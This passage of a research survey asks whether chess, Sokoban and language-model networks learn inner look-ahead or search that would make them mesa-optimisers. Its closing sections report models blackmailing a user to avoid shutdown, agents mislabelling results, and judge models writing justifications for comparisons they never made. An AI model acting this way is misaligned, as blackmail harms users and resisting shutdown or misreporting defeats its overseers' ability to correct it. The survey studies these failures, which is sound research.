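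Behzadian and colleagues attribute the advantage to repeated updates that carry the consequences of one cell to others. That could happen without search, by elimination that doesn't compare alternatives. If a row contains a 7, one update can rule out 7 in the row's empty cells, and the next can use what remains to fill a cell elsewhere. An evaluator would be searching if it tentatively placed a 7, followed the consequences to a contradiction, and then tried a 4. Both methods need several updates, and an evaluator using either would outperform one limited to a single update.

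Reading out the model's answer after every update can help distinguish elimination from search. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) describes this procedure for grid puzzles. A steadily growing set of correct cells would suggest elimination, while digits that appeared, caused conflicts and then disappeared would suggest search. The procedure could still miss a search that took place entirely in the scratchpad, which never has to resemble an answer.

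## Is there look-ahead inside chess networks?

Like AlphaZero's network, the network in Leela Chess Zero learns from a tree search's visit counts and the results of games. In match play, it is used within the same kind of search. If that search makes look-ahead inside the network unnecessary, the network should judge positions without looking ahead. Researchers can test this by switching off the tree search and examining a single forward pass.

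In 2021, McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero using probes, small models trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations, and found many concepts familiar to human players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work on AlphaZero also found concepts specific to the machine that people could learn. These studies did not settle whether the network looks ahead, because a network can represent a concept such as king safety without considering any future move.

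### Choosing the positions

In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for look-ahead directly in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Their version of Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. With one forward pass per move, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it calculates a move's probability from the final activations of the piece's starting and landing squares. The researchers guessed that it would also store information about later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

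They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They discarded every puzzle that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve it. They also discarded the puzzles Leela failed, because they would not have known which continuation to look for. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

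In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should be using information about h4 before it plays the knight move.

### Patching, attention and probes

The main test, activation patching, is a causal intervention. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, such as one with a piece removed. They then repeated the first run, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered version. If this lowered the probability of the right move, that square had held information the choice depended on. To avoid detecting shallow rules, they used alterations that changed Leela's choice a lot but the weaker network's only a little.

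They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. They compared this with the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55, or from 50% to 37%. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers were unsure why, but suggested that the reply was usually obvious.

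They next examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. Each of the network's 360 heads has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, they set to zero only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

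Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, so the network could not use what the rook would do there. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with longer continuations. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

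A probe applied after layer 12 predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The researchers found similar results for the value output, which shares its layers with the policy output, so the look-ahead serves the evaluator as well as the planner.

These experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult tactical positions. They follow a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines. The experiments also could not have revealed an objective other than winning, because they used only puzzles in which the network had chosen the winning move.

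### Calculation or long patterns

One critic argued online that the network might just have learned patterns that span several moves. It could recognise "a knight can be sacrificed on g6 and a rook can reach h4" as one complicated pattern, without working through the moves. The critic tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move, and it chose the right first move in slightly more than half. A player who had seen a mate would be certain of winning, but in the mating problems Leela solved, its value output gave White only about a 40% chance of winning, regardless of the mate's length. In the mating problems it failed, the figure was about 30%.

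One of the 2024 paper's authors replied that these problems were probably too hard, and that Leela often found the first move by luck. The original study had guarded against lucky first moves by removing puzzles that a weaker network could solve. But the author also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the parameters store knowledge and patterns.

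*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could identify the seventh move's square more often than chance, but with low accuracy. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move. Its importance depended on the pattern of landing squares and was greatest when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the line ended in checkmate. A different head was more important in longer lines without checkmate.

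The same mechanism works at different distances, which supports look-ahead because a network that stored a separate pattern for every combination would not need a shared mechanism. But a general search procedure would not produce the network's dependence on particular patterns of squares. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

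### Does the network compare moves?

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The network therefore uses information about where both candidates lead, which is close to an inner search. However, the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate makes the others more likely, even if the network never compares them before its final step.

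Lin and colleagues found evidence that a newer Leela network, BT4, also handles candidate moves separately. They approximated its layers with thousands of simpler units, called features, many of which correspond to recognisable chess ideas. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the rival move.

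Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. But a pattern-matching network could also produce it, because the policy output calculates each move's score from that move's starting and destination squares. Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, would also need a criterion for judging where each line leads. Lin and colleagues catalogue some last-layer features for a high or low value of the whole position, but none that gives each line its own value. An adversarial search should also depend on the opponent's best reply. Cruz's probes could find the opponent's moves in the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's own moves.

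### Solutions that the last layers discard

Leela's network often finds a forced mate but doesn't play it, which wouldn't happen if an inner search chose the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports which move the network would choose after each layer if the contributions of later layers were switched off. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

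The researchers repeated the 2024 experiments on these puzzles and found that look-ahead still worked. The third move's square still influenced the right move's probability, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The last layers overrode the result in favour of safer play. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best adjustment solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

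The override went against the training objective. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these positions, the right move received 93% of visits on average. The network was probably never trained on such positions, and applied a preference for safety that usually works well.

BT4 can make a similar mistake when the mate is only one move away. In a position that Lin and colleagues examined, it gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and a queen capture that was checkmate only 28.8%. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the mate raised the queen capture to 91.7%. That pawn would not have affected a program that tried each legal move and checked for mate. In both networks, look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on the choice of move.

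### Playing without any search

Some researchers have trained networks specifically to replace search. The best-known attempt is described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2024 as "Grandmaster-level chess without search". They took 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce the 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

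The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. The table compares it with AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament between programs, and on 10,000 puzzles in which the whole solution had to be right. "Value output" means trying each legal move and choosing the one with the best resulting value, which is in effect a hand-coded search one move deep.

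| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

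By the usual Elo formula, Leela with 400 simulations would score about 96% against its own policy output, so the network alone does not come close to replacing the search.

The transformer did not memorise its answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. But strong play in new positions could come from patterns, from look-ahead or from both. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this network may look ahead too, because it resembles Leela's in structure and strength, but they did not test this. Among smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32. If these networks had been using every extra layer to search further, the deepest should have done better.

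The transformer's clearest weakness was finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced mate the same score of 100%, so it could switch between winning plans without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, which means the system that played on Lichess used some search. A chess master who reviewed its games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes.

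Later networks are stronger than the 2024 transformer, which was rated 2299. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network trained on games that Leela played with search. It was rated 2374 with one forward pass per move and 2466 when it scored every legal move. Programs that search are still far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these are on a different scale.

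Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games against people. They also measured how well the Chessformer network solves longer mates. To solve a puzzle, it had to keep the forced mate on every turn, choosing each move with a new forward pass. A mate in five gives it more chances to go wrong than a mate in two, so the last column below estimates its accuracy on the first move alone. This rough estimate, which does not come from the paper, divides each result by the one above it, assuming that every position after the first move is as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter.

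| Mate in | Whole line correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Accumulated errors therefore do not fully explain the decline. It fits look-ahead that weakens with distance, as in Cruz's probes, but a network that relies on recognising patterns would also do worse on rarer and more complicated ones. There was no such decline on the composed problems in the online critique, perhaps because the critic counted only the first move and the problems were unlike ordinary games.

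Skill at puzzles is also a poor measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original and won 169. Most of the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles, so it is hard to tell how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play.

### When the two outputs disagree

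If AlphaZero's policy and value outputs both relied on one inner planner, a win the planner found should show up in both. Grupen and colleagues tested this in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), using AlphaZero-style networks for tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four. These games are solved, so they knew the true value of each position. In tic-tac-toe, they checked every legal position.

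The program played tic-tac-toe perfectly with its tree search, but in some positions the policy output chose a winning move while the value output confidently predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited in training. AlphaZero's loss does not reward agreement between the two outputs, and the search kept the contradictions from showing during play. A longer account, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), adds that the policy output also played imperfectly without the search.

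This counts against a single planner that controls both outputs, particularly since some of the wins were only one move away. It is weaker evidence about chess, where the networks are much larger and the games longer. The two outputs could also share some look-ahead and use it differently. Leela's last layers discarded the solutions to some puzzles, and in 97% of those puzzles the value output rated the position after the right move better than the position after the move the network chose. That comparison takes extra forward passes with the moves already made, so it does not show that the two outputs disagreed within a single pass.

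### How far this favours an inner search

Leela's network learned to use moves at least two turns away, even though its tree search already examines such moves. This is strong evidence that look-ahead can be useful to a network even when a search surrounds it. We would expect this when the loss applies to the network's own outputs, as it does for Leela. The result may not carry over to designs such as TreeQN, where the loss applies to the output of the built-in search.

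The evidence for a hidden optimiser is much weaker than the evidence for look-ahead. Byrnes doubted that a network like AlphaZero's could contain a second planner, and nothing found in Leela amounts to a complete one. Leela's network follows a few forcing lines, uses information about at least two candidate moves, and sometimes discards the right answer. No experiment has identified a criterion it uses to judge the positions at the ends of those lines, let alone one that differs from winning. To show that the look-ahead counts as search under the 2019 definition, researchers would have to find that criterion and show that changing it changes the network's move.

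A fairer test of the two views would be to train identical networks with and without a surrounding search and compare how far each looks ahead. Miłosz and colleagues came closest to this. They took a network that had learned from Leela's search and trained it further on games in which neither side searched. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, and its rating rose by at most about 17 points. If the tree search had been preventing a much stronger internal search from developing, removing the tree search might have produced a larger gain. However, the extra training lasted only 2,000 steps, which may be too few for a network to develop a new algorithm.

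## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without built-in search

The chess networks all learned from programs that search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, instead trained a network to play the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone, with no search program to call or copy moves from. Researchers have since traced this network's planning in more detail than that of any chess network.

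### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level in these experiments is a 10×10 grid, including an outer wall, with four boxes. A program generated 900,000 levels for training. Guez and colleagues also made a medium and a hard set from levels that earlier versions of the network had failed ten times.

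The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid matching the level. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, one in each of 32 grids called channels. At each step of the game, the network runs the three layers three times, and each run updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. The memory then carries over to the next step. A final stage turns the memory into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward. The planner and evaluator therefore share nearly all of the computation, as they do in AlphaZero.

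At the research organisation FAR.AI, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a public copy with 1.29 million parameters, which they describe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their copy earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. A level solved in 30 steps, with no box pushed off a target, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. After each move, training changes the planner's parameters in proportion to

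$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the move, $v_t$ is the evaluator's estimate just before it, and $g_t$ is the reward that followed, with a later estimate from the evaluator in place of rewards further ahead. If the evaluator's estimate was 8 and the move led to 10, training makes that move more likely. The evaluator is trained to predict the reward the current planner will get. The two training targets therefore depend on each other, and both depend on the game's rewards. After training, the evaluator has no effect on play, because nothing uses its estimates.

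After a billion steps of training, the original DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN with built-in tree search, solved 57%. These networks differ in many other ways, but the result shows that built-in tree search does not guarantee good planning.

### Pacing and waiting

Guez and colleagues judged whether a network was planning by its behaviour, not by its inner workings. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. They trained the DRC only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. To give it more time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same image. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. The extra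 steps did not help a recurrent network whose memory was not laid out as a grid.

Six waiting steps raised the share of medium levels that the FAR.AI copy solved by 4.7 percentage points. With the wait, the network solved an additional 6.9% of all medium levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without waiting. Performance dropped slightly beyond 16 waiting steps.

Most of the gain came from avoiding hasty pushes. In the levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. In one of these levels, it started with the wrong box and blocked another box's path to its target. After waiting, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

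The agent also creates delays of its own. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, reports that on harder levels the agent paces before it starts pushing boxes. It walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops on the medium levels, most of them within the first five steps. Making the agent wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early loops. The forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that when the researchers replaced a loop in the middle of a level with the same number of waiting steps, 82% of the loops disappeared.

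The researchers then trained versions of the network that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more these networks stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training rewarded the delay itself, but it doesn't show that the network computes the value of extra time. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop did only slightly better than always guessing yes. The looping may just be a learned response to an unfinished plan.

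A reader of the forum post asked whether the network used the extra time to search. It might instead be extracting more complex features from the picture, as if it had more layers, and its behaviour alone can't show which.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC that they had trained themselves. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Each probe received only the network's 32 numbers for a single square. With 160 weights and no direct input from the rest of the level, it can't work out a route by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the picture of the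 level.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the grid, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, for several boxes at once. In one level, a direct route appeared first, but it was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. In another, the network switched a box to a different target. During five waiting steps, the arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour with steadily increasing accuracy.

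To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They changed the network's memory so that it represented "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random changes of similar size.

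| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on the hard levels. They changed the planned direction of a box and checked whether the agent pushed it that way, which it did 49% of the time on average. In many of the failures, the imposed push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The plan therefore guides the agent, but the network keeps revising it. When the researchers stopped interfering after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed that.

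### How the network builds a route

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights that produce these plans. They presented the work at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They identified 59 of the 96 channels in the network's three layers as path channels, which hold planned routes. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box there should go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the steps after that, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

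To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had built up over earlier steps, leaving only what the network could work out from one picture. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Group size explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

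The network extends routes through kernels, small tables of weights that link a square to its neighbours. A box pushed right lands on the next square to the right, so one kernel passes activation in the "push right" channel from a square to the one on its right. Another passes activation to the square on the left, because a box pushed right from there would land on the current square. Weaker kernels add turns by linking "push right" to "push down". Routes stop growing at walls and targets. These weights encode where each push leads, so the network learned a simple model of the game without being given one.

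Where two routes compete for the same square, each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the others. By the end of training, a channel's average weight was about 0.5 on itself and −0.2 on another channel. Suppose "push down" has a value of 1.0 and "push right" 0.9. If only these weights mattered, the next values would be 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25. The ratio would grow from 1.1 to 1.3, then to 1.8 and 5 over the next two rounds. The real update is nonlinear and has other inputs, but it also turns a small lead into a clear choice.

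The researchers confirmed this in a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both started about equally strong, but within two steps the first had suppressed the second. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

### One route from start to finish

Taufeeque and colleagues designed a 20×20 level that shows how these parts work together. The network first marks the start of a route at both the box and the target, then extends both segments. The segment growing backward from the target soon reaches a junction, where it can go straight on or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so the straight branch suppresses the turning branch.

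That was the wrong choice. The branch runs up to a wall, turns, and hits another wall by the fifth step. The second wall produces a strongly negative value in the path channel, and the kernels that extended the route carry this value back along it. The straight branch weakens at the junction until it can no longer suppress the other branch. The route then grows along that other branch and meets the part coming from the box by the ninth step.

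Other channels turn the finished route into moves. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so the network copies the "push down" route into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The network also adds a path for the agent to reach the box. Another set of channels picks out the direction at the agent's current square and spreads it over the whole grid, where the final stage reads it. Changing this signal changed the agent's move as intended 99.7% of the time. After each move, the new picture cancels the part of the route that the agent has completed.

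The researchers also tested the backtracking by making the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the blocked branch, and its planned route went through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at places where a route was fading next to a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

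### Does this count as search?

The FAR.AI researchers have not always given the same answer about whether the network contains a hidden optimiser. In a 2024 forum post, they called it a mesa-optimiser. In their 2024 paper, they concluded with low confidence that it did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because they had found no representation of a plan's value. In their 2025 paper, they state that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say it has only "sort of a value function".

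The network clearly meets part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because it represents alternative routes, works out where they lead, and keeps one. It is doubtful whether it also has an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a path channel's activation serves as both the plan and its value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. But the activation mostly reflects whether a route connects and how straight it is, and doesn't estimate how much reward the route will bring.

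A process can still count as search if it doesn't score routes. Breadth-first search, which extends every route by one step at a time, only checks whether a route has reached the goal, and programmers still call it search. The Sokoban network has channels that mark the targets, and its routes compete to connect a box with one of them. It seems reasonable to say that the network searches using a simple objective when it plans the route of a single box.

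Solving a whole level is harder than finding a route for one box because the boxes get in each other's way. The network plans for each box separately, and the researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. They have no clear label for 21 of the channels, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels. In one level, the agent keeps pushing two boxes onto the same target in turn, removing one to make room for the other. The network may choose the order of the boxes largely by rules of thumb and use search to find the routes.

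These findings also answer most of the forum reader's question. The network uses extra time to lengthen routes and abandon blocked ones, and changing the responsible weights or activations has the expected effect. But search and feature extraction overlap here, because the network extends a route with the same kind of operation that image networks use to detect edges, and the features it extracts are candidate routes. A network without memory might do something similar across its layers. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on Sokoban, a probe could read a long-term plan from it too. The plan formed over the early and middle layers of a single forward pass, but they didn't trace whether that network compares alternatives.

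The DRC's evaluator probably does no searching of its own. A probe given only the average of each channel over the whole grid could account for at least 95% of the variation in the value output. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value output roughly counts the squares on the planned routes. This count would be a good estimate of value, since each remaining step lowers the total reward by 0.1. They also looked for separate values for competing plans and found none. If they are right, the planner and evaluator both depend on one inner search, and the evaluator only measures that search's result.

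### Shortest route or first to connect?

The reward penalises every step, so a perfect planner would choose short routes. The DRC usually does too, but its path channels don't represent a route's length. It tends to choose shorter routes because they take less time to grow from one end to the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between the two using a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each without its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger at the target because of the straight-line kernels. When they left out the last three squares of the longer route and the last two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one. They conclude that the network really values plans that are close to completion, and that this departs harmlessly from the reward.

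It is debatable whether this amounts to a different objective. Someone who tampered with a breadth-first search halfway through could also make it return a long route, but we wouldn't infer that its objective was to find long routes. It normally finds short ones because of the order in which it explores, and the same is true of the DRC. The experiment shows that the network's criterion is cruder than the reward and agrees with it only under normal conditions. Showing that the network pursues something its designers would object to would take a test like the maze with blue doors and red objects, which these experiments did not include.

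### Larger levels

The network's final stage only accepts grids of the size used in training, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the memory, which let the network attempt levels of any size. In a public collection of levels made for human players, it solved 64 of the 484 that were larger than 10×10 in both directions. The largest had three to four times the area of the training levels. One level needed 128 waiting steps before the network could solve it.

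The network solved a level made of long zigzag corridors at every size up to 15×15 but failed at every larger size, however long it waited. According to the 2025 paper, activation fades as a route grows, and after 10 to 15 squares too little remains to extend it. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25×25. A factor of 1.4 made it unstable on a 40×40 level, where a route looped and the other activations changed chaotically.

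These failures come from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, since the agent pushes boxes part of the way and gets stuck. The repair is also good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers could predict which weights to change.

### A network shaped like its problem

Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the network the researchers studied most closely, this competition appeared within the first 1% of training. The result is therefore not a fluke of one training run, but it may depend heavily on the network's design. The DRC's memory has a place for every square, its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, and in Sokoban a box moves one square at a time. With this design, gradient descent could build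 a route-finder by adjusting a few small tables of weights that apply everywhere on the grid. Each improvement to those tables probably helped immediately, because extending a route by even a few squares makes the next push better.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but nobody has traced its mechanism. The Sokoban network also has only about 1% as many parameters as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, and recurrence lets it revise a plan over as many steps as it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that transformers and other designs may learn quite different algorithms. The options in a delivery schedule do not lie next to each other on a grid, so a language model that searched through them would have to represent them in some other way, which researchers would first have to identify.

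## Language models used as planners and judges

The text a language model writes is an obvious place for it to represent alternative delivery schedules. Given a list of deliveries, it might write out one order for the lorries, find that two of them would reach the same loading bay at nine o'clock, and try another order. Developers use the term "reasoning model" for a model trained to work through problems in writing before it answers. The same language model, or another one, can then score the schedule.

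### How a reasoning model learns from scores

Developers start from a language model that can already predict text. They give it a problem, let it write several attempts, score each one, and adjust the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely. A common method compares each score $r_i$ with the average score of the *n* attempts:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training then changes the parameters in proportion to $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, where *x* is the problem and $y_i$ is everything the model wrote in attempt *i*, including its reasoning. If four schedules score 8, 4, 4 and 0, $A_i$ is 4 for the best, −4 for the worst and 0 for the other two, which have no effect. The group average serves as the baseline, as the evaluator's estimate did for the Sokoban network. Every word in an attempt gets the same credit, so training also reinforces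 mistakes in the reasoning if the final schedule scores above average.

The scores can come from a checker, a program that tests the answer, for example by running a piece of code. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions problem-solving and theorem-proving data in that model's reinforcement learning, and such tasks suit checkers well. Where no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model, a network that gives each text a single number. It learns from pairs of answers, in each of which a person preferred one:

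$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other. If the reward model scores $y_w$ at 2 and $y_l$ at 1, it assigns a 73% probability to the person's choice, and the loss is 0.31.

A generative judge is a language model that writes out its reasons along with its verdict. Developers can train it the same way as the planner. The judge writes several assessments of a schedule, and those with the right verdict, according to a person or a checker, score higher. The schedules usually come from other language models, possibly including earlier versions of the planner. If the planner then learns from the judge's scores, each model's training target depends on the other, and the person or checker provides an outside standard. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting such judges, cites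 a test of this kind of training in which researchers trained a model on a language model's feedback and then had people rate the result.

A judge model's written reasons can affect its score only if they come before the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that when the output format puts the score first, the model produces the score and then writes a justification for it. That justification may describe a careful comparison of schedules that the model never made.

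### Abilities that arrive with the model

AlphaZero's network began with random parameters, so any search inside it must have developed while it learned to plan and evaluate. A language model, however, has usually learned to predict text, much of it by people who plan, bargain and deceive, before it becomes a judge. The arguments about whether scoring schedules would favour an inner search therefore cover only part of the question, because an optimiser could have formed while the model was learning to predict text.

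Google DeepMind researchers have traced some unwanted traits to supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Another model, the teacher, often writes these responses. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits of a version of Gemini trained only in this way: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a very contrived scenario. Removing the examples that displayed unwanted traits often worked surprisingly badly. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but leaving out those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda conclude that these two traits came largely from the teacher.

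Confusion about the date is clearly a habit and not an objective, but blackmail is harder to classify. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and add mislabelling to the failures of frontier models acting as agents. A model that blackmails a user might weigh its options and choose blackmail because it works, or it might have inherited a tendency to continue such stories in a particular way. The teacher experiment shows where the behaviour came from, but not which explanation is correct.

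Reinforcement learning can also make an inherited trait more common. In a simple model of selection, let *p* be the share of attempts that show the trait and Δ*r* the average amount by which they outscore the rest:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

Training can make a trait more common if it appears in 1% of attempts and those attempts score well, but it cannot reinforce a trait that never appears. Real training is more complicated, because changing the parameters for one purpose also changes other behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help to show whether a model acquired a goal in its role as a judge or already had it.

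### Search that people can read

A judge that writes out alternative schedules and scores the proposed one against the best of them is an optimiser by the 2019 definition. Its search runs over many forward passes and uses the written text as memory. Training produced this search, as it would have produced any search inside AlphaZero's layers, but here anyone can read the options and the comparison.

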